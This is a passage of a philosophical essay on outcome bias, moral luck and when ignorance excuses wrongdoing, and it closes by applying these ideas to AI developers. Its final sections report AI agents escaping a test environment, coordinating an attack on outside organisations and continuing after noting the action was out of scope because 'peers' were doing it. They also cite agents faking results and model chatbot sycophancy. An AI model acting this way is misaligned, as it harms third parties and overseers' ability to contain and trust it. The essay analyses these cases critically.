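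Kneer and Skoczeń (2022) ran ten experiments with 2,043 people to find out why outcomes affect blame, reported in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*. After reading about a harmful result, people thought the harm had been more likely all along, so they saw more negligence and blamed the person more. Some, but not all, of the remedies the researchers tried reduced this bias.

These results favour the view that people treat harm as evidence of carelessness. That inference is reasonable when we don't know what risk somebody took, but it goes wrong here because Baron and Hershey's students knew that the risk was 8%, and the man's death didn't raise it.

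The side-by-side judgements may be skewed too, because when two stories differ only in their endings, participants can easily guess what is being tested and may give the answer that sounds fair. No survey can settle who deserves blame, but the experiments do weaken the case for moral luck. Its defenders often rely on the claim that we all feel Ben is more blameworthy, and many people seem to stop feeling that once they compare him with Clare.

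### When should praise and blame follow results?

Praise and blame can change behaviour as well as reflect what people deserve. Consequentialists, who judge everything by its effects, think we should use them in whatever way works best. In *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?*, Tomasik (2013) asks when it works better to judge people by results and when by expected value, the average result to expect given what was known.

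Judging by results works well for small acts that people repeat often. Tomasik imagines Mariko, a girl in a fishing family who kills each fish quickly so that it won't suffocate. She succeeds 99% of the time, but when she fails, the fish suffers more than if she had left it alone. If a success feels like +1, a failure like −1 and leaving the fish like 0, killing it quickly averages 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. Mariko will therefore learn to keep doing it, even if she blames herself for every failure. She doesn't need a theory of fish or probability to learn this, so judging by results helps people whose theories are wrong.

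Judging people by results works badly for rare, high-stakes decisions. Nobody can learn to handle a nuclear crisis by trial and error, so leaders who ran a serious risk of war deserve criticism even if no war followed. Judging by results also misleads people who already know the odds. In another of Tomasik's examples, someone repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Each heads sends one extra chicken to a factory farm, and each tails spares two. Each toss spares half a chicken on average, so a run of heads is no reason to stop. But someone who feels losses three times as strongly as equal gains will experience heads as −3 and tails as +2, and will want to give up. Praising her for making the right choice, whatever the result, can keep her going.

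Employers face the same problem. Suppose an employee's project will bring the company between $100,000 and $300,000, depending partly on luck. A 50% commission would average $100,000, but many people would rather have a guaranteed $90,000. Paying for effort spares employees the risk, though it can reward a hard worker who achieves nothing.

Judging by expected value has its own weakness, because people can adjust their beliefs until the option they prefer looks best and then claim they meant well. Tomasik calls this cheating and doesn't count it as a good intention. The obvious safeguard is to ask what the evidence supported, not what the person had persuaded themselves to believe, which would leave Ben without a defence.

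Tomasik's case for judging by results assumes that we can see them. The healer in the earlier example couldn't see that his drink was preventing recoveries, because he gave it to everyone. Praise from grateful patients would reinforce his mistake, as would judging him by the results he can see. Judging him by his own estimate of the drink's value would be no better. In a case like his, it would help more to praise him for leaving some patients untreated and counting how many recover.

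## When does ignorance excuse?

William Clifford's essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) begins with a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old and badly built, and he has begun to doubt that it is safe. An overhaul would be expensive, so he tells himself that the ship has come through many storms, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that it is ungenerous to suspect the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe, and he wishes the passengers well. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

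Clifford concludes that the owner is guilty of the passengers' deaths. His sincerity doesn't excuse him, because he had no right to believe the ship was safe on the evidence he had. He had stifled his doubts when he should have investigated them. Clifford then supposes that the ship is sound after all and makes this voyage and many others safely. He thinks the owner would be just as guilty, and "would only have been not found out", because his guilt depends on how he came to believe the ship was safe, not on whether it sinks.

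Clifford went on to claim that it is always wrong, for anyone, to believe anything on insufficient evidence. That is too strict, since a tourist who trusts a stranger's directions does nothing wrong. His verdict on the shipowner is easier to accept, because the shipowner had a doubt, could have settled it, and was risking other people's lives. But many people who do harm with good intentions never had a doubt. Ben, who gave a child syrup from an unlabelled bottle, felt sure that it was medicine. If nothing made him doubt that, it is harder to say what he did wrong before he gave the child the syrup.

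### The earlier choice

One answer is to look for an earlier choice that left the person ignorant. Holly Smith (1983), in *Culpable Ignorance*, calls this a *benighting act*. Talbert (2013) adapts one of her examples, in which a doctor gives a patient the wrong treatment, believing it is the best care she can provide. Suppose a journal that warned against the treatment had reached her a month earlier, and she had thrown it away unread to get home early. Throwing it away was her benighting act. The shipowner's was letting the ship sail without an inspection he had already thought of, or perhaps reassuring himself beforehand.

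Smith describes three traditional views of such cases. Conservatives hold that culpable ignorance is no excuse, so the doctor is fully to blame for giving the wrong treatment. Moderates think it excuses her partly. Liberals think it excuses her completely, so she is to blame only for throwing away the journal.

The control principle supports the liberal view, even though that view sounds lenient. A colleague who also threw the journal away but never had a patient who needed that treatment would be just as blameworthy as the doctor.

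### The regress argument

In 1997 Michael Zimmerman used the idea of a benighting act to argue that people are to blame for far less than we think. Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy later gave their own versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets the argument out at length, and it goes roughly like this:

1. If people do wrong out of ignorance, they are to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant.
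2. People can't decide at will what to believe. So they are to blame for being ignorant only if it resulted from something they did or failed to do earlier, and they are to blame for that.
3. The same test applies to the earlier act as to any other. They are to blame for it only if they knew at the time that it was wrong, or were to blame for not knowing.
4. If they didn't know, we have to return to step 1 and look for an act that was earlier still. The search can end in blame only if we reach an act that the person knew to be wrong, all things considered, and did anyway.

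All blame therefore begins with an act the person knew was wrong, which philosophers call *clear-eyed akrasia*. Zimmerman and Rosen require the person to have been consciously aware at the time that the act was wrong. They also apply the argument to every kind of ignorance, including ignorance of right and wrong.

Rosen's example is a surgeon who orders type A blood for a patient with type B because she forgot to double-check the chart. She wasn't thinking about the chart, so she didn't know she was doing anything wrong. If she often forgets such things, she should have asked someone to remind her, and we can ask whether she knew that. If she couldn't have foreseen the lapse, Rosen thinks she is blameless.

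Even Clifford's shipowner might escape blame. He is guilty if he ever thought, "I ought to have the ship inspected, but I don't want to pay for it." But people who talk themselves out of a worry don't usually think this so plainly, and he may have felt at every step that he was just being fair to the builders.

Zimmerman concludes that much of our ordinary blame is mistaken. Rosen adds that we can hardly ever tell whether someone's ignorance resulted from an earlier act they knew was wrong, so we are hardly ever entitled to blame them. Neither conclusion makes the acts themselves right, as Rosen noted in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999).

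### Doubts and dormant beliefs

Few philosophers accept the conclusion, but they disagree about which step to reject. One weakness is that step 1 treats all ignorance alike. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, compares two poisonings. Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, blamelessly believing that it is sugar, and she isn't to blame. Alice thinks the powder is equally likely to be sugar or cyanide and spoons it into Bob's coffee anyway. Alice doesn't know that it is cyanide either, but we can blame her without asking how she came to be unsure. So Anne's excuse is at most her false belief, not her ignorance alone. On this objection, which Harman develops from a paper by Alexander Guerrero, ignorance doesn't excuse people who suspect they may be doing harm and carry on regardless.

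Harman says much the same about a doctor who forgets to check a chart and prescribes an antibiotic to which the patient is allergic. The doctor knows that she ought to check the chart, although the thought isn't in her mind, and she doesn't believe that skipping it is acceptable. Harman claims only that Rosen has given no reason to think the doctor is blameless, not that she is blameworthy.

Other critics argue that people can be to blame for acting against a belief they aren't conscious of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Susan, whose libertarian friends keep telling her that she needn't pay her taxes. Their arguments don't convince her, but she wants to fit in, so she persuades herself that they're right and doesn't pay. Unconsciously, she still believes that she ought to pay. It seems fair to blame her, and the shipowner may be in the same position.

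### Vices and capacities

None of this applies to people who never doubted themselves and had no buried belief that they were wrong. William FitzPatrick argued in 2008 that they can still be to blame if a vice kept them ignorant. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. As FitzPatrick describes him, Potter sincerely thinks that his aggressive conduct is permissible. He has never knowingly neglected to examine it, but he is too arrogant or incurious to take criticism of it seriously. FitzPatrick thinks Potter's ignorance is culpable as long as we could reasonably have expected someone with his abilities and opportunities to inquire further. This in effect rejects step 3, because Potter can be to blame for failing to inquire even though he didn't know that the failure was wrong.

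Levy replies that it isn't reasonable to expect this of Potter. To change his mind by reasoning, Potter would have to start from considerations that he accepts, and he thinks his critics aren't worth listening to. Levy is right that it is hard to recognize one's own arrogance. But his view of blame implies that people have a better excuse if they become more thoroughly arrogant, which is hard to believe.

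FitzPatrick's view implies, sensibly, that Chadwick had an excuse in February 1849, but not after Snow's figures of 1854 if arrogance stopped him from taking them seriously. The regress argument implies that he had an excuse at both dates, unless he had at some point knowingly refused to look into the matter.

Some lapses don't seem to involve a vice. George Sher describes Alessandra, who leaves the family dog in her van on a hot day while she collects her children from school. This normally takes a few minutes, but she gets caught up in a dispute about a punishment, forgets the dog for several hours and finds it unconscious. She is fond of the dog, and leaving it for a few minutes was reasonable, yet most people would blame her. Sher and several others explain this with *capacity views*, on which a person can be blamed if she should have known and could have known. Alessandra had the information,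 time and mental abilities she needed, and nothing serious stopped her from using them.

It is hard to say what "could have known" means. Sher's test is whether Alessandra would have remembered the dog in a suitable range of similar situations. Suppose she remembers it on 99 of every 100 ordinary school runs, but would remember it on only 10 of every 100 afternoons as upsetting as this one. Whether she could have remembered depends on which afternoons we count as similar. Randolph Clarke and Fernando Rudy-Hiller look at how a person has done in the past, but her record helps little if she has never had such an afternoon.

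Levy also objects that nobody can remember things at will. Remembering therefore depends partly on chance, and he thinks we can't reasonably expect people to do what depends on chance. That seems too strong. We expect trained pilots to notice a warning light, and they nearly always do, although they don't decide to notice it.

Levy and Talbert suspect that we blame people like Alessandra because we see the harm and wrongly infer that they didn't care. This would resemble the outcome bias that psychologists have found in other judgements. But a 2019 experiment by Murray and colleagues suggests that people judge responsibility for forgetting mainly by whether the person had a good enough chance to remember.

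For factual mistakes, capacity views give the most believable answers, because they make the excuse depend on how hard the truth was to find. A family doctor who told parents in 1975 to put babies to sleep on their fronts could hardly have been expected to put the scattered studies together. It was more reasonable to expect this of a health ministry, or of someone writing a childcare book for millions of readers, because they had more time to look and far more babies depended on their advice.

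### Mistakes in law

In the English case of *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), Menlove built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgement, and shouldn't suffer for not being more intelligent. The court rejected this and judged him by what an ordinary prudent person would have done.

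Someone who falls short of that standard without realising the risk is *negligent*, while someone who knowingly takes a serious and unjustified risk is *reckless*. Negligent people usually have to pay compensation, but serious crimes more often require at least recklessness, with exceptions such as manslaughter by gross negligence. In 2003 the House of Lords quashed the arson convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to newspapers behind a shop. They expected the papers to burn themselves out, but the fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. The boys weren't reckless because they hadn't realised that the building was at risk.

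Legal systems also differ on whether a mistake has to be reasonable. If a man hits a stranger because he honestly but wrongly thinks the stranger is about to attack him, English criminal law judges him on the facts as he believed them to be. Most American states also require reasonable grounds for his belief.

By these definitions the shipowner would be reckless if he let the ship sail while he still had doubts, but only negligent once he had talked himself out of them. It would be odd to judge him less harshly for deceiving himself. In similar cases, many courts apply a doctrine of *wilful blindness*, which treats people who deliberately avoid confirming a suspicion as if they knew.

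Ignorance of the law rarely excuses anyone. A smuggler who knows what is in his suitcase usually can't escape conviction by saying he thought it was legal. Many philosophers and theologians have taken a similar view of people who know what they are doing but don't know that it is wrong.

### The erring conscience

The twelfth-century philosopher Peter Abelard took the opposite view. In his *Ethics*, he says that to sin is to consent to what one believes is wrong, and so to show contempt for God. People who persecuted the martyrs because they thought it would please God were not guilty in that sense. They would have sinned more seriously by going against their consciences and sparing their victims. Abelard still denied that the persecutors' intentions were good, because he thought a good intention must aim at what really is good, and they were mistaken about what was good. A church council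 at Sens condemned him for claiming that those who crucified Christ in ignorance had not sinned.

In the *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas says that it is always wrong to act against one's conscience, even when it is mistaken, because that means choosing what one believes to be evil. But following a mistaken conscience excuses people only if the mistake isn't their fault. If a man sleeps with another man's wife because he mistakes her for his own, he is excused. If he does it because he thinks adultery is permitted, he isn't, because he ought to know God's law. This second man does wrong whether he follows his conscience or defies it, but Aquinas says he isn't trapped, since he can give up his error.

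Ogle (2022), in *You Should Have Known*, draws on Aquinas's account of negligence to argue that people can be accountable for sins they are completely unaware of, but only if they could have known better. Aristotle thought that people are to blame for not knowing general moral truths. *Moral Idiots and Blameless Brutes* defends him on the grounds that the average person acquires the necessary minimum of moral knowledge when very young. This defence works for truths that every society teaches, such as that it is wrong to murder your neighbours, but less well where everyone a child knows teaches the same mistake.

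### Huckleberry Finn and Himmler

Mark Twain's novel *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* is about a boy in that position. Huck has grown up in Missouri among people who never question slavery, and he is helping his friend Jim escape from Miss Watson, who owns him. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience torments him because he thinks he is robbing an old woman who has never harmed him. When Jim says he will steal his own children out of slavery if he can't buy them, Huck is shocked and sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Then two men hunting runaway slaves ask Huck whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he despises himself for his weakness.

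In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) uses this episode to show that sympathy can defeat a bad morality. He points out that all of Huck's reasons favor betraying Jim. Huck has only a feeling against it, and he never thinks of that feeling as a reason to question his principles.

Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler praised them for having carried out mass murder and yet "remained decent fellows". He told his doctor that destroying the Jews would be a great burden for him. He also suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which the doctor blamed on a divided mind. Bennett concludes that Himmler had moral principles, though vile ones, and that they overrode his sympathy.

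There is little evidence that Himmler had to overcome much sympathy for his victims. He needed the men listening to his speech to continue the killing, and feeling sorry for oneself is different from feeling sorry for one's victims. In the same speech, he said he didn't care whether 10,000 Russian women collapsed while digging an anti-tank ditch, as long as the ditch got dug. Still, he seems to have thought of mass murder as a duty, so people can do terrible things out of something that feels like conscience.

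Bennett's third case is Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian who taught that God justly torments sinners forever and that the saints in heaven will rejoice to see it. Edwards seems to have felt no conflict, perhaps because he thought people should pity only those whom God pities.

Bennett recommends letting sympathy put pressure on our principles, as it did for the poet Wilfred Owen. After his experiences in the First World War, Owen could no longer believe that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. But Bennett doesn't think sympathy should always win. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor should hand the child over anyway. Principles also help people behave decently when they are angry, depressed or not feeling very kind.

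### Does Huck deserve praise?

Bennett sees Huck as a soft-hearted boy with bad principles. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, thinks that on such a reading Huck does the right thing only by accident. In her own reading, Huck keeps noticing how much he and Jim have in common as they travel together. They speak the same way, know the same things and share the same superstitions. At one point Huck surprises himself by apologising to Jim. He never puts it into words, but he has begun to see Jim as a person, and this makes him reluctant to hand Jim over. Jim's being a person is also why it is right to help him, so Arpaly thinks Huck acts for the right reason without knowing that it is one, and deserves praise.

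She contrasts him with an imaginary extremist called Ron, who sees nothing wrong with killing people in general but thinks it is wrong to kill a fellow Jew. Ron would very much like to kill Tamara, but he doesn't, because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. Sparing her is right, but he deserves no praise for it, because he doesn't care that she is a human being.

Philosophers disagree about Huck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paulina Sliwa thinks people deserve moral praise only for doing right intentionally, which requires knowing what is right. Zimmerman thinks Huck is to blame, because he did what he believed to be wrong, and Aquinas would presumably have agreed. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* (2024) questions whether Huck was weak-willed and argues for moral incapacity instead, which would mean he couldn't bring himself to betray Jim.

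Arpaly's reading explains more of the story than Bennett's. Huck changes his mind about Jim in particular, after weeks in his company, which involves more than being unable to bear seeing someone in trouble. We should want people to do the same, even if it is a mistake by their own standards.

### Is moral ignorance an excuse?

*Culpability and Ignorance* (Rosen 2003) defends the view that moral ignorance can excuse as fully as factual ignorance. Its main example is a slaveholder in the ancient world, where slavery didn't depend on a theory that some races were inferior, and many slaves were prisoners of war. Everyone agreed that being a slave was a terrible misfortune, but nobody suggested that keeping slaves was wrong. The slaveholder knows the facts, thinks about morality as much as most people do, and hasn't ignored any argument against slavery. Rosen thinks it would be unfair to blame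 him for failing to see that slavery was wrong when nobody around him saw it either.

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams is suspicious of such cases. Slaveholders lived off their slaves, so they had a strong reason not to look closely at what they were doing. If they failed to see that slavery was wrong because they didn't want to, they resemble Clifford's shipowner, even if their whole society did the same.

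Harman thinks people can be to blame even if they have thought honestly and hard. One of her examples is a businessman whose brother tells him that his methods are ruthless. He takes this seriously, discusses it at length and concludes that pursuing profit is best for the economy. Another is a father in the 1950s who cares about behaving morally and saves to send his sons, but not his daughter, to college. She criticises FitzPatrick for assuming that anyone who gets business ethics wrong must have been careless, since careful people get most moral questions wrong some of the time.

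Harman also argues against extending the excuse from factual to moral ignorance. In her view, Anne is blameless because nothing she knew counted against what she did. As far as Anne could tell, she was putting sugar in coffee. The slaveholder, however, knows that he is holding people captive and forcing them to work. Anne's case therefore supports excusing people who don't know the facts that make their act wrong, but not people who know those facts and fail to see that the act is wrong.

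This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the two kinds of ignorance must excuse equally. It doesn't show that moral ignorance never excuses, and Harman doesn't claim to have proved that. She proposes that people ought to believe the moral truths that bear on what they do, and that failing to believe them often shows that they don't care enough about what matters. If their upbringing made the mistake almost inevitable, she says they were unlucky to become bad people in that respect but are still to blame. Mason (2015) is more lenient, holding that unfortunate formative circumstances can undermine one kind of blameworthiness.

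Harman's proposal fits the slaveholder better than it fits, for example, a doctor in 1950 who tells a dying patient that he will recover, because she believes a kind lie is the right thing. Suppose she is wrong, and he had a right to know. She knows she is lying, so she isn't like Anne. But her mistake comes from caring about his distress and overlooking his right to decide how to spend his last months. She deserves much less blame than the slaveholder, and perhaps none. So whether a mistake shows contempt for the people affected seems to matter more than whether it is factual or moral.

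Part of the disagreement is about what blame is. Talbert thinks we blame the slaveholder in response to the contempt his actions show, and that a slave has good reason to resent him whether or not he could have known better. Levy and FitzPatrick connect blame with deserving bad treatment, and such treatment seems fair only if we could reasonably have expected him to do better. These positions are compatible, because we can think very badly of how the slaveholder treated people and still doubt that he deserves to suffer for it as much as someone who knew it was wrong.

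### Wanting to do right and caring about people

The cases of Huck, Himmler and Ron also bear on how well good intentions predict results. Philosophers distinguish wanting to do whatever is right (*de dicto* concern) from caring directly about the things that make acts right or wrong, such as another person's pain (*de re* concern). Someone with only *de dicto* concern will do whatever they believe is right, so they will act wrongly whenever one of their moral mistakes applies. Huck believed that helping Jim escape was wrong, so if he had been more conscientious, Jim would have gone back to slavery.

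Someone who also cares about people directly may be unable to carry out a wrong act that their principles require. In an example with invented numbers, people's principles require 1,000 acts, some of which are wrong. Sympathy stops them from doing 60% of the wrong acts, but it sometimes misleads them too, and stops them from doing 5% of the right ones.

| Acts that are really wrong, per 1,000 | Wrong acts that sympathy prevents | Right acts that sympathy prevents |
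|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 25 |
| 100 | 60 | 45 |
| 10 | 6 | about 50 |

Sympathy helps most when the principles are worst. In the bottom row, it does more good than harm only if a wrong act does more than about eight times as much damage as a right act does good. People in every row are likely to think they belong in the bottom one. But cruel acts often do far more damage than an ordinary good act does good, so even people who are fairly sure of their principles have some reason to stop when following them means hurting someone.

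Sympathy is least reliable for people we never meet. Huck had spent weeks on a raft with Jim, but he might well have felt nothing for a stranger. Some people also hold moral beliefs that lead them to expect sympathy and ignore it. Himmler described his men's distress as a test of their strength, so they did not see it as a reason to stop. A kind person can also misjudge what will hurt others, as Morton's morally incompetent professor did.

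## What follows for the builders of AI systems?

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded a research institute to hasten the arrival of *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. He assumed that anything so intelligent would work out what was right and do it. Within a few years he had changed his mind, and he now expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with today's methods. But the institute had attracted people who wanted to build it. The founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, met an early investor through the institute's 2010 conference, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start that company. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares regret these effects and call for a worldwide halt to efforts to build superintelligence.

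### Mistaken or malicious?

In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares ask why people would build something that will kill them too. They think money and rivalry are part of the reason. An engineer who expects another company to destroy the world anyway may feel he might as well take the salary. But Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on ordinary error. Founders overrate their chances, people get used to terrible risks, and an exciting idea is hard to give up when nobody can test it yet. They also suspect that many executives who say AI could end the world have never really pictured it.

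Anaesthetists are a good example of well-meaning people getting used to a risk. In the 1950s anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000. That rate looked low next to the complications of surgery, so each death seemed like bad luck, and the rate stayed about the same for more than two decades. Simple monitoring standards later cut it by a factor of about a hundred.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who understood the danger didn't start AI companies. If so, the founders would be too optimistic as a group even if the average person judged the risk correctly. This is similar to the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person ends up making the decision.

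Yet some of these optimists put the risk of catastrophe high. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. Amodei's estimate is at least 10,000 times as high.

The bridge comparison leaves out what happens if the company stops. A bridge that nobody builds can't fall on anyone, but Amodei's company thinks somebody will build powerful AI whatever it does. If so, the relevant figure is how much its participation raises or lowers the risk. An executive could accept a 25% risk without deluding himself if he had good reason to think the risk would be 30% without him. So the dispute depends more on that belief than on anyone's state of mind, which Yudkowsky and Soares admit they are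 guessing at.

Not everyone quoted is making a factual mistake. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI systems replaced humanity. If he is wrong, his mistake is moral. Elon Musk has said that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it, which is hard to call a good intention.

### The case for taking part

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape the behaviour of its Claude models, calls the company's position "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers focused on safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. It adds that commercial success pays for research on the most advanced models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

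This is a serious argument, since a careful company that withdrew might change nothing except who was in the lead. But it holds only if taking part doesn't make the race much worse. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% without the company, and its safety work cuts that by a fifth, to 16%. If competition from the company also makes its rivals hurry, raising the risk by a quarter, the chance is back at 20%. In practice, nobody can measure either effect well.

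The premise that AI is coming regardless is also partly self-fulfilling. If five companies each carry on because they expect the other four to, each is right about the others, even though all five might have preferred to stop. A company that believes the premise should therefore put real effort into an agreement that would make the premise false. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people who cite competition with China rarely raise the idea of a treaty.

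Askell and colleagues admit that parts of the company's current thinking may later look "deeply wrong", and they promise to revise it. They also say that humanity can make some mistakes but must avoid irrecoverable ones. Revision helps only with mistakes that show up in time, and the company has a financial incentive to believe that it should carry on. Clifford's shipowner had a similar incentive to believe that his ship was safe, and he would have judged better if someone who didn't own the ship had inspected it.

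### Safety research that does harm

Some AI researchers try to avoid this problem by working only on safety. Andrew Critch, who has long worked on AI risk, argues that no technical field, including safety research, is certain to help humanity. For example, a method that makes AI do what its user intends will also help a user who wants to build something dangerous, and a truthful AI will give truthful answers to someone with a harmful plan. Tools for understanding how a model works internally help its developers improve it, which may speed up an AI race.

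Critch thinks safety advances nearly always bring powerful AI sooner, because companies immediately use them to improve their products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer, seems to be an example. Paul Christiano and others developed it partly as safety research, and it then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Christiano has argued that it did more good than harm.

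Critch wants safety researchers to work out explicitly who will use their ideas and for what, because their model of the world has to include other people as well as machines. He isn't against safety research, and he doesn't think faster progress is always bad. If researchers held back for years while computing power grew, the first dangerous system might improve very suddenly.

Most safety research may still be worth doing. If the main danger is that nobody can control advanced AI, better control helps on average, even if some people misuse it. But a researcher can do excellent technical work and still be wrong about whether that is the main danger.

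### Tests that weren't isolated

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a widely used library of open-source code. An *AI agent* is a system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running programs, without a person directing each step. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests it had set up wrongly.

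Both companies thought they had closed off their tests from the outside world, but they were wrong about their own equipment, and their agents attacked organisations that had never agreed to take part.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that OpenAI was negligent. He says it took a common kind of agent, gave it dangerous abilities, removed restrictions and released many copies with poor containment. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will win a navigation contest. He thinks people who believe that humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way. He accepts that OpenAI may also have wanted a good score before selling shares to the public, but thinks futurist beliefs explain more of the carelessness.

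Newport and Yudkowsky both think the developers are mistaken about the world, but they disagree about how. Newport says that these companies have no idea how to build superintelligence and are many inventions away from it, while Yudkowsky fears they will succeed. Newport's confidence is hard to justify when AI systems have improved so quickly, but his criticism of the tests doesn't depend on superintelligence being far off. If it is, the companies took the risk in pursuit of something they were nowhere near building, and if it is close, they have even more reason to contain the agents they test. A developer can fairly reply that someone has to find out what these agents can do before criminals use them. That justifies testing the agents, but not in a setting where they can reach other people's computers.

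Whether ignorance excuses the companies depends partly on what they had reason to suspect, and they now have many reasons to suspect that their safeguards can fail. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the research organisation METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test. Researchers told Axios that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A company that still relies on the same kind of containment has less excuse than it had before this evidence, just as an official who sent sewage into the river in 1856 had less excuse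 than one who did so in early 1849.

The agents' own conduct is harder to attribute to a mistake. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes METR's finding that agents "recognized" that the attack was unintended and continued anyway. One agent wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope, but gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing.

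If a person wrote that, we would say they knew they were exceeding their instructions. It isn't clear that an AI system can deserve blame, and what a model writes while working on a task is imperfect evidence of what produces its behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also had only six days at OpenAI's offices. Still, the agent had already written that the attack was out of scope, so telling it this would have added nothing. OpenAI needed to fix what the agent was trying to do as well as what it knew.

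### Trying to help and managing to

An AI system that is trying to do what its operator wants is usually said to have *intent alignment*, a name Christiano gave in 2018. He compared such a system to a human assistant who is doing their best but may still misunderstand an instruction, not know that an action has a side effect, or not realise that the operator would mind it. He counted these as failures of competence and wanted to treat them separately, because he thought that getting a system to try was more urgent.

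In the two-option model from earlier, intent alignment makes the agent benevolent but doesn't change its accuracy, *p*. A company may be running a million copies of an aligned system, and if the system's accuracy is below one half, each copy will usually do the opposite of what its operator wants.

Askell and colleagues attribute most foreseeable cases of unsafe or unhelpful AI to a system that has harmful values, has limited knowledge of itself, the world or its situation, or lacks the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. The first two causes match the distinction between intentions and world models. The wisdom missing in the third is close to what Aristotle called practical wisdom, and to what Morton's professor lacked.

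Suppose someone asks a medical chatbot how much of a painkiller to take. A chatbot with harmful values might recommend a brand because the manufacturer paid for it. One with limited knowledge might give a dose that is wrong for a patient with liver disease. One that lacks wisdom might know the right dose and care about the patient, but list the one urgent warning among twenty trivial ones. More medical data would help only the second chatbot.

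The constitution mostly relies on judgement instead of strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. For example, Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. They prefer rules when mistakes would be very serious, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when people could manipulate a system that has no firm commitments.

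Anthropic's constitution also asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its other ethical judgements, even when it is confident in its reasoning. The reason it gives is that training is imperfect, so any version of the model may have harmful values or mistaken views that no one has noticed. This resembles the limit that protected patients from both the overconfident doctor and the greedy expert. The drawback is that a system that is right when its overseers are wrong will also have to give way. The constitution describes what Anthropic is aiming for, and it says that training may not always produce it.

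### Agents that learn the wrong lesson

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) models how AI systems could get stuck with false beliefs. It uses Berk-Nash equilibrium, the idea that explained the healer who treated everyone.

The first example is *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. The agent aims for the user's approval and can either agree or give an honest correction. If it believes users approve of agreement with probability *θ*, it mistakenly assumes they approve of honesty with probability 1 − *θ*. Its model therefore excludes users who usually approve of both.

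Let *p*ₛ be the true chance of approval for agreeing, *p*ₕ the true chance for honesty, and *π* the share of the time that the agent agrees. The value of *θ* that best fits its experience is

*θ*\* = *π* *p*ₛ + (1 − *π*)(1 − *p*ₕ),

and the agent prefers agreeing whenever *θ*\* is above one half.

Suppose users approve of agreement 70% of the time and of honesty 90% of the time. An agent that always agrees sees 70% approval, wrongly infers that honesty would get only 30%, and keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest sees 90% approval and stays honest. An agent that mixes the two drifts towards agreeing once it agrees more than two-thirds of the time.

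| Approval for agreeing | Approval for honesty | Where the agent ends up | Best choice for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | Agreeing | Agreeing |
| 30% | 70% | Honesty | Honesty |
| 70% | 90% | Either, depending on how it starts | Honesty |
| 30% | 40% | Switching back and forth | Honesty |

In the last row, whatever the agent does gets so little approval that it concludes the other option must be better. An agent with a correct model would be honest whenever honesty gets more approval than agreement, which is true in half of the possible combinations of approval rates. This agent is sure to end up honest only if honesty gets approval more than half the time and agreement less than half the time, which is true in a quarter of them.

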